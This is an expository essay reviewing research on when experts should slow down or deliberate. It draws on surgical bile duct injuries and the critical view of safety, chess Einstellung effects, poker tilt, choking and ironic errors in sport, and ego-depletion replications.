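*Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) describes several ways in which surgeons shifted from automatic to attentive work. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010), a summary for hospital staff, lists four. Some surgeons stopped the operation to look at a scan or ask a colleague. Some told people to turn off the music or be quiet. Others let the conversation continue but stopped taking part. In the mildest form, "fine-tuning", a surgeon attended to a small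 difficulty without interrupting the routine, and her hands might not slow down at all. Surgeons also described "drifting", in which they kept working automatically when they should have paid attention, and made an error or nearly did.

A companion paper based on the interviews, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), divides the triggers into planned and unplanned ones. Before the operation, a surgeon may plan to take care at a step that is always risky, such as tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or at a point where this patient's scan looks abnormal. An unplanned trigger may arise during the operation, such as a tumour stuck to surrounding tissue. The advantage of a planned trigger is that she doesn't have to notice anything unusual at the time. Planned triggers aren't available in all medical work. In *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound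 consultations*, a study of radiologists, all the triggers were unplanned, such as an unexpected image or a remark by the patient.

*Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases* (Leung and Moulton, 2010) reports early results from further interviews. Surgeons said they sometimes fail to slow down because of time pressure, distractions and tiredness, but also because of ego and other people's expectations. An overconfident surgeon who finds something odd may look for a reason to dismiss it.

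These studies describe what surgeons do and say, and can't show that slowing down prevents complications. Moulton's team chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement and had no comparison group. Difficult operations probably produce both more pauses and more complications, so counting complications could wrongly make pausing look harmful.

Another problem is that slowing down "when you should" is good by definition, so the advice is useful only if somebody can say when that is. St-Martin, a researcher in Moulton's laboratory, showed videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 of them, and asked them to think aloud. The surgeons agreed about some of the moments that called for concern but differed considerably about others. If experts watching the same video disagree about when to worry, it is hard to teach a trainee to slow down at the right time.

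### Cutting the wrong duct

Gallbladder removal shows why a surgeon may not sense that anything is wrong. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct. In about one in a thousand keyhole operations, by one estimate, she injures the main duct, and the patient may need major repairs.

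In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Way, Stewart and colleagues analysed 252 of these injuries using the surgeons' reports, X-rays and 22 unedited videotapes. In 61 per cent of cases, the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct, cut it deliberately and removed part of it.

The videotapes show how this happened. Connective tissue held the lower end of the gallbladder against the main duct and hid the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the main duct seemed to run straight into it, as she expected the cystic duct to. She then carefully cleared the tissue around the main duct, which let it move with the gallbladder and made it look even more like the cystic duct.

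Way and colleagues attribute 97 per cent of the injuries to visual illusion and only 3 per cent to poor technique. The first figure depends partly on their definitions. They counted it as misperception when a surgeon followed the usual procedure but cut a duct she had misidentified, although one could also call this a failure to check. They also studied only operations that had gone wrong, so they couldn't say how often surgeons had seen the same appearance without being misled.

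Still, their evidence that the surgeons felt no doubt is strong. In 188 of the 252 cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Unlike an impatient surgeon who overrides a worry to carry on, these surgeons had no worry, so telling them to slow down when something seemed wrong would have made no difference.

Looking again may not help either, if she makes the same assumption. Some surgeons routinely injected a dye and X-rayed the ducts during the operation. In 43 cases the X-ray showed the injury, but the surgeon interpreted it correctly in only nine. Surgeons who took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury found it in 17 of 18 cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since these surgeons had probably seen other signs of damage, but it suggests that a check works much better when the person making it is looking for a mistake.

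### A rule for surgeons who have no doubts

In 1995 Steven Strasberg and colleagues proposed a rule that doesn't depend on suspicion. The surgeon cuts nothing until she has the *critical view of safety*. She must clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the cystic duct, the main duct and the liver, and separate the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver. She must also see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the cystic duct and its artery.

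If the surgeon has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct, this extra work should reveal the error by uncovering the parts that the illusion hides. Pausing alone wouldn't change what she sees. The rule is based on a prediction that surgeons will sometimes be certain and wrong, but a surgeon can follow it without believing this about herself, as long as she accepts that her confidence isn't enough to justify cutting.

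She can't always meet the conditions. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* estimates that the view is unobtainable in around 10 per cent of operations. If she fails after a reasonable attempt, she learns that the operation is difficult and that she should consider a safer alternative, such as leaving part of the gallbladder behind.

Almost all international surgical societies endorse the rule, but the evidence that it reduces injuries is weaker than their support suggests. The most impressive figure, cited in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, comes from retrospective studies of several hospitals and is two injuries per million patients when surgeons routinely obtain the view. However, *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* gives a general injury rate of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, or 3,000 to 5,000 per million,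 and reports that this rate has hardly changed over the years.

If the rule cut injuries more than a thousandfold, its widespread use should have clearly lowered the general injury rate. Surgeons may endorse the rule more often than they satisfy it. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons in Yemen obtained the view in only 31 of 97 operations. Another possibility is that surgeons obtain it mostly in easy patients, who would have been safe anyway.

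*Critical View of Safety* (2024) illustrates the second problem. One surgeon operated on 309 patients and obtained the view in 247 (79.9 per cent), none of whom had surgical complications. She was less likely to obtain it in patients with acute inflammation or previous surgery, so the two groups weren't comparable. The sample is also too small to show whether the rule prevents injuries. At a typical injury rate of 0.4 per cent, 247 patients would have about one injury on average, and there would be none 37 per cent of the time even if the rule had no effect.

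A randomized trial would avoid these problems, but it would need nearly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. Many surgeons would also refuse to let chance decide whether they followed a rule they already consider essential.

Researchers can more easily measure whether a prompt makes surgeons follow the rule. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* describes a study by Mascagni and colleagues of a "5-second rule", which required surgeons to pause and assess the view before cutting. After it was introduced, surgeons obtained better views and switched more often to a safer operation. The study compared earlier and later operations, so other changes could have contributed, and better views do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. But the pause takes little time, adding up to about 14 hours over 10,000 operations. If injuries occur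 once in a thousand operations and the pause prevents a tenth of them, those 14 hours would prevent one serious injury.

A pause can sometimes delay urgent treatment. When a patient's heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, the emergency team has to start chest compressions and defibrillation at once. *The medical pause* uses this as an example of a problem that an experienced doctor handles well automatically. *Learners' perceptions of the medical pause* adds that novices may not know when to pause, and suggests that a team leader or a decision aid could signal when they should.

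### Composure and tiredness

For *Do expert surgeons use mental skills to improve their surgical performance?*, Anton, Yurco and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven prominent surgeons with at least 15 years of experience. All seven planned operations as a series of steps and used a method of managing their attention. Six mentally rehearsed operations, often while washing their hands beforehand, and five used relaxation techniques such as taking a few deep breaths. None had received formal training in these skills.

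The surgeons had to notice that they were becoming tense before they could do anything about it, which is a modest form of self-monitoring. But the evidence is self-reports from seven surgeons who had seen the questions in advance. Nobody checked whether their patients did better or whether less distinguished surgeons do the same.

*The perceived benefit of intraoperative stress modifiers for surgeons* reports an experiment on a three-minute pause with a sugary drink during a simulated operation. Most participants said the pause made them more alert and better at solving problems, but it did not reduce their stress as measured by heart rate, the hormone cortisol or a questionnaire. They may have been right about their alertness, but their impressions are poor evidence that they made better decisions.

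Tiredness seems to affect judgement more than practised movement, according to a meta-analysis and other studies cited in a review, *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2024). The review also describes an experiment in which 15 surgeons did exercises on a robotic simulator for four hours. Their performance declined after two hours and kept getting worse. In another study, experienced surgeons made fewer errors when their mental workload was higher, while novices made more. Perhaps the experienced surgeons had saved their attention for the harder parts, as Moulton's model would predict.

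Rodriguez-Reyes, Salem-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon*, argue that the many small decisions of an operating day gradually wear down a surgeon's judgement. Their narrative review has 13 main references and no formal assessment of study quality. Their best evidence comes from 4,471 robotic prostate operations. Those later in a surgeon's day took longer and led to more complications, even after adjustment for differences between patients. This is a good reason to schedule difficult operations early, but it doesn't show that decisions are the cause, because by the afternoon the surgeon has also been standing or sitting for hours, may have missed lunch, and is working with a tired team.

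### A familiar move that hides a better one

Surgeons' mistakes are hard to study experimentally, because nobody can give a hundred surgeons the same patient. Psychologists can give a hundred chess players the same position. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, used this to study the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution prevents people from seeing a better one. ("Einstellung" is a German word for a mental set.)

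The experimenters asked strong chess players to find the quickest checkmate. The position contained both the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which the king's own pieces block its escape, and a less familiar mate in three moves. In a second version, the experimenters moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move mate still did.

Players who saw the second version easily found the quick mate, but many who saw the first version did not. The familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players three standard deviations weaker. If one standard deviation is 200 rating points, as chess researchers usually assume, that is a gap of 600 points, at which the stronger player would normally score about 97 per cent. The very best players were less susceptible, so expertise gave players the familiar idea but, at a high enough level, also protected them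 from it.

Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes how players reacted when they learned that the quick mate had also been available on the first board. One said, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

These players had held back their first response. They had found the smothered mate but had been told to find the fastest solution, and they believed they were looking for a faster one. Bilalić and colleagues recorded the players' eye movements and reported in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010) that the players kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The first idea directed their attention to information that fitted it, so the extra time helped them little.

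Removing the familiar solution helped when looking for longer did not. A player can't move the bishop in a real game, but she can imitate the experiment by pretending her first idea is illegal and asking what she would play instead. The critical view of safety similarly requires the surgeon to uncover new evidence instead of examining the old evidence for longer.

The effect also has limits. In a later eye-tracking experiment, the experts all avoided the familiar move in positions where it was a blunder. A first idea seems most dangerous when it is good enough to satisfy the player.

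### First thoughts and second thoughts

In most positions, further thought does improve a chess player's moves. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, describe a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who gave players five minutes on each position and asked them to think aloud. The experimenters then used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move he finally chose. The final moves were better, for strong and weaker players alike, and especially in difficult positions. The table shows how often players ended up with the first move they had mentioned:

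| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players (average rating 2194) | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players (average rating 1836) | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players changed their minds less often than the weaker ones in easy positions, but not in difficult ones. They seem to have known roughly when their first idea was good enough.

Vidulich and Tsang found that even chess grandmasters play worse when they have less time. They compared the games of 20 grandmasters in ordinary tournaments, with about three minutes per move, and in blitz tournaments, with about 7.5 seconds. They measured how much worse each move was than a computer's choice, counting a pawn as 1. The average loss per move was 0.20 in ordinary games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

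They also found that in 11 world championship matches, moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones. This does not show that intuition is better, because the champions chose when to move quickly, presumably when the right move was clear. Just before the deadline at move 40, when they had to hurry whatever the position, their fast moves became much worse. Some of the good fast moves may also have come from deliberation, since a player can think during her opponent's turn.

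Research on handball seems to point the other way. In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed players videos of attacks and stopped each one at the moment of decision. Each player immediately said what he would do, then listed any other options he could think of and chose the one he thought best. The first options tended to be better than the later ones. Johnson and Raab called the strategy of using the first option "take the first".

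The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Johnson and Raab compared first options with later ones, while Moxley and colleagues compared first options with final choices. A player's first idea can be better on average than her second and third, but she can still gain by considering all three if she can tell which is best.

Suppose a handball player thinks of two options, and the first is the better one 70 per cent of the time. If she compares them, she picks the better one 80 per cent of the time, but the defence may move while she thinks. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the opening closes, she chooses and uses the better option only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so she should take the first. In chess, the position does not change while a player thinks. If her first move is best only 30 per cent of the time in a difficult position, and comparing moves lets her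 pick the best one 60 per cent of the time, thinking doubles her chances.

Familiarity with the subject matters as well as time. When Raab and colleagues repeated an earlier chess experiment with somewhat lower-rated players, they no longer found a clear advantage for the first move. The earlier experiment, *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in positions that required short-term calculation than in those that required long-term planning, especially under time pressure. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) tested people on basketball and on recognizing fake designer handbags, and also found that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

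But experience makes first ideas trustworthy only if it corrects the bad ones. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, emphasize that people need immediate and accurate feedback, which they can get only if the task is predictable. A handball player sees within a second or two whether her pass has reached a teammate. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year, with an injury rate of one in a thousand, will injure a main bile duct about once in ten years, and she will probably not realize it during the operation. Each of the other 999 operations makes her more confident that she can recognize the cystic duct. She may therefore be an expert at the operation but have had almost no practice at recognizing this illusion.

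### Tilt

Poker players get plenty of feedback, but much of it is misleading, because good decisions often lose and bad ones often win. They also face a more emotional impulse. A player is "on tilt" when frustration, usually after an unlucky or unfair-seeming loss, leads him to play worse than he knows how to. Typically he bets on weak hands to try to win his money back.

For example, suppose there is $150 in the pot and a player must pay $50 to stay in the hand. If he has a 10 per cent chance of winning, calling loses him $30 on average (0.1 × 150 − 0.9 × 50), so he should fold. He needs a 25 per cent chance to break even. Normally he would fold without much thought. On tilt, he may call even though he could still do the calculation, or he may persuade himself that his chances are better than they are. If he makes five such calls, he will lose $150 on average, but about 8 per cent of the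 time he will win at least two of them and come out ahead, and he can then wrongly conclude that playing angrily works.

Most research on tilt relies on players' descriptions of themselves. In surveys of online players, such as Palomäki, Laakasuo and Salmela (2014), those who say that losing upsets them more also report more severe tilting. This is weak evidence that poor emotional control costs players money. Players may not remember their sessions accurately, and someone who has lost a lot may blame a few bad evenings rather than admit that he usually plays badly. Losing also causes frustration, so a link between the two doesn't show which came first. A better test would use complete hand records to check whether a player's decisions, rather than his results, got worse after a big loss.

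Many players precommit to stopping for the night once they have lost a certain amount. Like the surgeon's rule, this limit doesn't require the player to recognize that his judgement has gone. However, he can also reach it through bad luck alone. If he is still calm and better than his opponents, stopping means giving up a profitable game, so the limit is worth having only if he tilts often or badly enough that the losses it prevents exceed the profits he gives up.

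## How deliberate control can spoil a practised skill

Thinking more would help a poker player on tilt, but it can hurt a golfer facing a short putt to win a tournament. She has made the stroke thousands of times without thinking, but now she takes great care over it and misses. Psychologists call this *choking*, which means performing worse than one's skill allows because of pressure to do well. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* reports that monkeys choke too. They did worse at a skilled reaching task when the reward was very large.

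### Two explanations of choking

According to *explicit monitoring* theory, pressure makes people self-conscious, so they attend to the steps of an automatized skill, one they have practised until it runs without step-by-step attention. Beginners have to control each step of a putt separately. With practice the steps merge into a single routine, and attending to them splits it up again. Beilock, Carr and colleagues explain in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002) that the golfer then has to start each piece separately, which slows her down and creates a chance of error at every join. If her putt splits into six pieces and each of the five joins goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, she will spoil about one putt in ten.

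According to *distraction* theory, pressure makes people worry about failing or about what others will think, and the worry takes up working memory they need for the task.

The theories predict worse performance in different tasks. Someone multiplying large numbers in her head needs working memory throughout, so worry should harm her performance, but attending to the steps shouldn't, because she has to do that anyway. An expert's short putt needs little working memory, so worry should do little damage, while attention to the stroke could do a lot. A novice's putt is more like the multiplication, so worry should harm it more than attention to the stroke.

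Each theory could be right about a different kind of pressure. *Pressure in the spotlight* describes a distinction that DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) drew between *monitoring pressure*, which comes from being watched, and *outcome pressure*, which comes from the stakes. An audience might make a golfer think about her swing, and prize money might make her worry. A tournament has both, so a missed putt there is poor evidence for either theory. High stakes may also over-excite people and animals, and all these processes may interact.

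### Golfers and footballers

In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr published an experiment in which 54 novices learned to putt. According to Scientific American, one group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting task, and a third practised in front of a video camera after hearing that a golf professional would assess them. Only the camera group did as well in the final test as before it, according to Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure*.

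If distraction caused choking, we would expect the group that had practised with distractions to cope best. But listening to random words isn't much like worrying about failure. The people in front of the camera also had to worry about a professional's verdict, so they may have got used to worrying as well as to being self-conscious.

Beilock, Carr and two colleagues tested the effect of attention more directly in 2002. They asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball 1.2 to 1.5 metres across an indoor carpet and make it stop on a target. In one condition the golfers attended to the swing and said "stop" at the exact moment the club head stopped moving. In another they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. Their putts stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they attended to the swing and 13.7 cm away when they listened for tones. Practice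 putts with no extra task averaged 15.1 cm from the target, which was not clearly different from the average with tones.

In the second experiment, ten novice and ten experienced footballers, all right-footed, dribbled a ball through a line of six cones. In one condition they attended to the foot touching the ball, and when they heard a tone they said whether they had just used the inside or the outside of it. In the other they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever it came up. The table gives their average times in seconds:

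| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.0 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Experienced, right foot | 6.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.9 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players when they used their right foot but helped them when they used their left. While attending, they were faster with their weaker foot than with their better one. Novices did better with either foot when they attended to it. Their improvement over the practice runs may be partly due to practice, since those runs always came first. The order of the other two conditions varied.

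The experienced players got faster when they did the same task with their left foot, so the strangeness of announcing which side of the foot they were using probably doesn't explain why they did worse with the other foot. However, the experiment was small, with each average based on two runs by ten people. Neither experiment put anyone under pressure, so they are evidence that attending to the steps of a practised skill can spoil it, but not that pressure makes people attend in this way.

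Other studies have found a similar reversal. Gray (2011) reports that experts got fewer hits or successful putts when they attended to their movements, while less skilled players did worse when distracted. In a 2008 study described in Scientific American, novice golfers struggled when they had to putt quickly, and experts did worse when they took their time.

The evidence about habitual self-monitoring is more mixed. *The effects of internal representations on performance and fluidity* found that people's tendency to control their movements consciously did not predict how well they did at a precision task. But the participants were not under pressure, and earlier studies had found that people with this tendency did worse only under pressure. *Facing the fear*, a review of research on musicians, reports that over the last decade researchers have increasingly proposed distraction theory's explanation,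 that anxiety draws attention towards threats and away from the task.

### Trying not to overshoot

A golfer can also go wrong by trying to avoid a particular mistake. To explain this, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) that trying to control one's mind involves two processes. An *operating process*, which takes effort, looks for thoughts that fit the aim, such as the thought of a gentle stroke. A *monitoring process*, which takes very little effort, looks for signs of failure, such as the thought of the ball rolling past the hole.

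Usually the operating process has the stronger effect, and the monitoring process is useful because it detects lapses. But if the golfer is anxious or doing something else that takes mental effort, the operating process has less capacity. The monitoring process continues as before and keeps her sensitive to the idea of hitting the ball too far. Woodman and Davis point out that the monitoring process, which protects against failure, is then also responsible for it.

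In *The Putt and the Pendulum* (1998), Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff tested whether the theory applies to movement. They told novice golfers not to hit the ball past the target, and the golfers overshot more when they also had to remember a six-digit number. In another experiment, people held a pendulum and tried to keep it from swinging in a particular direction. It swung more in that direction when they counted backwards in their heads or held a brick in the other hand. These errors were also more evident when people could watch what they were doing, which fits the theory because watching gives the monitoring process more to detect.

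The putting result may just show that people are less accurate when anxious or distracted. Woodman, Barlow and Gorgulu (2015) tested this possibility with hockey penalties and darts in *Performance when anxious suffers specifically where least desired*. They compared errors in a zone that people had been told to avoid with errors elsewhere. When people were anxious, they hit the forbidden zone more often but made no more errors of other kinds.

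*A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023) found 24 studies of such errors, of which 22 broadly supported Wegner. The review covered only published studies, most of them small. Even if the effect is real and each study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, at least 22 of the 24 would succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. If each had a 60 per cent chance, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. Probably, then, some unsuccessful studies went unpublished, or researchers counted ambiguous results as successes.

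In one of the two exceptions, *Implicit overcompensation* (2008), golfers told not to leave the ball short hit it too far, the opposite of an ironic error. The paper proposes that people told to avoid an error overcompensate, whether or not they are under mental load. The ball also went further in Wegner's experiment, so a general tendency to hit harder when distracted might explain part of both results. In the other exception, a 2021 study by Gorgulu and Gokcek, highly trained volleyball players served into the forbidden zone no more often when anxious, although their other errors changed.

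But skill doesn't always protect people. An earlier study by Gorgulu found ironic errors in 57 elite athletes, the only elite group in the review. None of the 24 studies took place in a real competition.

The wording of a coach's instruction may affect performance. Under mental load, trained dancers kept their balance better when told "hold steady" than when told "don't wobble". In a study of simulated penalties, the footballers prone to ironic errors kicked closer to the goalkeeper when told either to avoid him or to pass the ball beyond him than when given a neutral instruction. Even a positive instruction may therefore harm performance if it mentions the thing to avoid. It would be safer to tell the player which part of the goal to hit.

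### Attending to effects instead of movements

Gabriele Wulf, who studies how people learn movements, recommends an *external focus*, on the effect of a movement, over an *internal focus*, on the body. A golfer, for example, would attend to the club or the ball instead of her arms. In Wulf's 1998 experiments, people on a ski simulator learned better if they attended to its wheels than if they attended to their feet. Wulf and her colleagues think that an internal focus makes people control their movements consciously, which disrupts automatic control.

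Wulf's advice agrees with Beilock's results for experts but not for novices, because Wulf gives it to learners too. Coaches and therapists have widely adopted it. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021), a meta-analysis that Wulf co-wrote, found that an external focus improved immediate performance by 0.26 standard deviations and performance on later tests of learning by 0.58.

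*Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same data. If researchers are more likely to publish studies that favour an external focus, the published average will be too high. Nobody knows exactly which results have gone unpublished, so McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models with different assumptions and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. They found strong signs of reporting bias. After correction, the estimated benefit for immediate performance was 0.01 (95 per cent interval 0 to 0.17), and the data favoured no effect by nearly six to one.

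On later tests of learning, the corrected estimate was 0.15, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.74 and the data favoured no effect by only 1.3 to one. An external focus might therefore still help people learn, perhaps substantially.

The results also varied widely between studies. McKay and colleagues estimate that the true effects on immediate performance have a standard deviation of 0.40. If these effects follow a bell curve, an external focus would help by more than 0.2 in about three situations out of ten, and an internal focus would help by that much in another three. Nobody has yet shown which situations favour which focus, and some of the variation may come from flaws in the studies.

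Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, dispute the reanalysis by McKay and colleagues. They confirm that the published results are lopsided in the way reporting bias would make them, but argue that the advice still holds after correction. Their milder method, which adds estimates of missing studies to balance the published ones, reduced the estimated benefit for performance by only 0.09. This result does not answer McKay and colleagues, whose models allow for kinds of selection that the milder method can miss. Zeng and colleagues also wrongly describe the reanalysis as using a single selection model, when it averaged many.

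*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the statistical method that McKay and colleagues used, makes a stronger objection. The method gives weight to the possibility that the effect is exactly zero, and its assumptions also shrink the estimates from models in which the effect is real. An estimate of 0.01 therefore doesn't prove that the average benefit is negligible. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the original estimate of 0.26 was right.

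Newer experiments are also mixed. *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers* (2024) found that what junior skiers attended to made no difference to their slalom times. In *Comparison of internal vs. external vs. holistic attentional focus in golf putting*, children putted better with any of three instructions about attention than with none. Having something to attend to may have mattered more for these children than what they attended to.

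Wulf's advice is therefore worth trying, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. Beilock and colleagues' dribbling experiments didn't test this advice, because they compared attention to the foot with an unrelated task, not with attention to the ball. Those experiments were small, so they could still have overestimated the effect they measured.

### Whether experts should think

Philosophers have drawn broader conclusions from choking. Hubert Dreyfus held that experts at their best don't think about what they are doing. In his view, beginners follow rules, but experts see what a situation calls for and respond directly. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to throw wildly to first base on easy plays but could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think.

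Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues in her 2016 book *Thought in Action* that experts often think about what they are doing, including their movements, and often do better because of it. Distraction theory, which holds that athletes choke because worry leaves them paying too little attention to the task, could support her view. *Choking Under Pressure*, a philosophy blog post, points out that this theory runs counter to the idea that experts perform best without thought.

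Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain take an intermediate view, which they call "mesh". Practice makes the details of a movement automatic, which frees the expert to think about strategy and how the situation is changing. Their view resembles the models of self-control that combine deliberate strategies with practised responses.

Dreyfus seems right about the stroke in a short putt, since Beilock's golfers putted no worse while listening for tones. But their task involved very little strategy. On a real green a golfer has to judge the slope and speed before she putts, and a distraction while she does so could easily make her lose the hole. The tones also came only about once every two seconds, which left the golfers some attention for the putt. Those who putted less accurately missed more of the target tones, and Beilock and colleagues suggest that these golfers were paying more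 attention to their putting.

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain would advise the golfer to think about the line of the putt and leave the stroke to her practised skill, which fits these results well. Montero can object that saying "stop" at the end of a swing is pointless, and that the experiments don't rule out that a golfer might benefit from a thought about her stroke that she has chosen for that purpose.

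Skilled pianists in a 1972 experiment could sight-read music while repeating words they heard, with no clear loss of accuracy, so experts evidently don't need to attend to every finger movement. But a pianist playing a fast passage from memory in a concert may want to play more softly than she did in rehearsal because the hall is resonant. If she loses her place, it also helps to know where the next phrase begins, because she may not be able to restart by habit from the middle of the passage.

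Some direct evidence favours thinking about the music rather than the fingers. According to *Repeated stage exposure reduces music performance anxiety*, Mornell and Wulf found that musicians played with greater technical precision under pressure when told to adopt an external focus. This fits the intermediate view, but McKay and colleagues found reporting bias in similar research, so the finding deserves only limited weight.

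Suppose an unexpected gust of wind hits a cyclist on a fast descent. She has to correct her steering at once, and if she stopped to work out how to move her arms she might fall. A moment later she can notice that the hedge beside the road has ended and that more gusts are likely, so she slows down and moves away from the edge. Dreyfus describes the steering correction well, and Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain describe the change of plan.

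Dreyfus could reply that an experienced cyclist would slow down without thinking, too. That is plausible if she has ridden in many crosswinds, but less so if she hasn't. Dreyfus also accepted that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar and they have time. The remaining disagreement is about how much thought helps in difficult but familiar situations. The cyclist example is an illustration and does not show how real cyclists ride.

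### What an expert can safely monitor

Beilock and colleagues distinguish attention to the steps of an action from attention to the plan before it and the result after it. They cite research by Kanfer and Ackerman in which attending to goals and results harmed the performance of novices but helped people at later stages of learning. Novices need their attention for the movement itself, while experts have some to spare. Successful tennis players, for example, spend a lot of time during matches examining the results of their own and their opponents' shots.

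The evidence therefore suggests that once the details of a movement are automatic, a person can usually monitor her aim, situation and results without spoiling the movement, provided that she doesn't try to control those details while she is moving. The left-footed dribbling shows that this depends on how well she has practised the particular movement rather than on her general expertise. The surgeons who slow down at a difficult point also fit this pattern, since they mostly attend to the anatomy and the next decision rather than to how their fingers move.

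A similar condition probably applies to holding back. If the wind rises as a golfer prepares to hit the ball, she can step away, choose another club and start again. This stops the whole action before it begins and leaves her swing intact. Holding back her wrists halfway through the swing would interfere with one part of a routine that she has practised as a whole. This is an inference, because the experiments tested what happened when people monitored the parts of a skill, not when they inhibited them.

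A golfer who knows that she starts thinking about her wrists under pressure can use that prediction to prepare. Telling herself not to think about them could backfire if Wegner is right, because part of her mind would keep checking whether she was thinking about them. She might do better to decide beforehand to think about the line of the putt. Beilock and colleagues suggest that attention to plans and results could help both by improving the plan and by leaving less attention for the stroke.

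A golfer may still need to attend to her wrists if her technique has a fault, because automatic control will repeat the fault, and she has to work through the stroke part by part to correct it. In *On the importance of critical thinking* (2016), Toner and Moran argue that elite athletes must alternate between internal and external focus to keep improving. Her putting may get worse while she makes the change, so she would be wise to make it in practice, well before a tournament.

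## When persistent restraint costs more than it gains

A golfer who interferes with her own stroke finds out within seconds. Diets, long projects and personal rules require restraint for hours or years, and the harm from it builds up more slowly. A person can tire herself out, focus so much on resisting that she has too little attention left for the task, wait for a reward that isn't coming, or keep a rule long after it has stopped helping her.

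### Effort and fatigue

In a 1998 study, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues brought hungry students into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students could eat chocolate, while others had to leave it alone and eat radishes. Everyone then worked on puzzles without knowing they were unsolvable. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average and the chocolate eaters after about 19. A third group, who had seen no food, lasted about 21 minutes. The researchers concluded that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect they called *ego depletion*.

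Hundreds of experiments followed, most with the same two-task design. Hagger and Chatzisarantis's own meta-analysis of the published studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, as they recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016). With an effect that large, the average person who hasn't just used self-control does better on the second task than about 73 per cent of those who have. But another meta-analysis found that small studies had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

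Laboratories then began to test the theory together, fixing their methods in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) pooled results from 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.15). Dang (2016), in a commentary with the same title, objected that the first task was too weak. In Baumeister's version, people get used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then have to override the habit when the rules change. The replication used the complicated rules without first having people form the habit.

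Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, restored the habit that participants had to override. In 20 of their 36 laboratories, everyone crossed out every "e" on one page, and half then followed new rules about neighbouring vowels on a second page. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice, which was impossible for two of the three figures. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a trip for five minutes, half of them without using the letters A or N. Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

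Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 people but excluded 1,068 under preset rules, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. Among the rest, the effect was 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14), and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, statistically significant but tiny.

People found writing without A and N extremely hard compared with ordinary writing, yet it had almost no effect on their later answers (0.01). The new crossing-out rules seemed only moderately harder than the old ones, but the effect on tracing was somewhat larger (0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24). The second tasks also differed, which limits the comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that a harder first task depletes people more.

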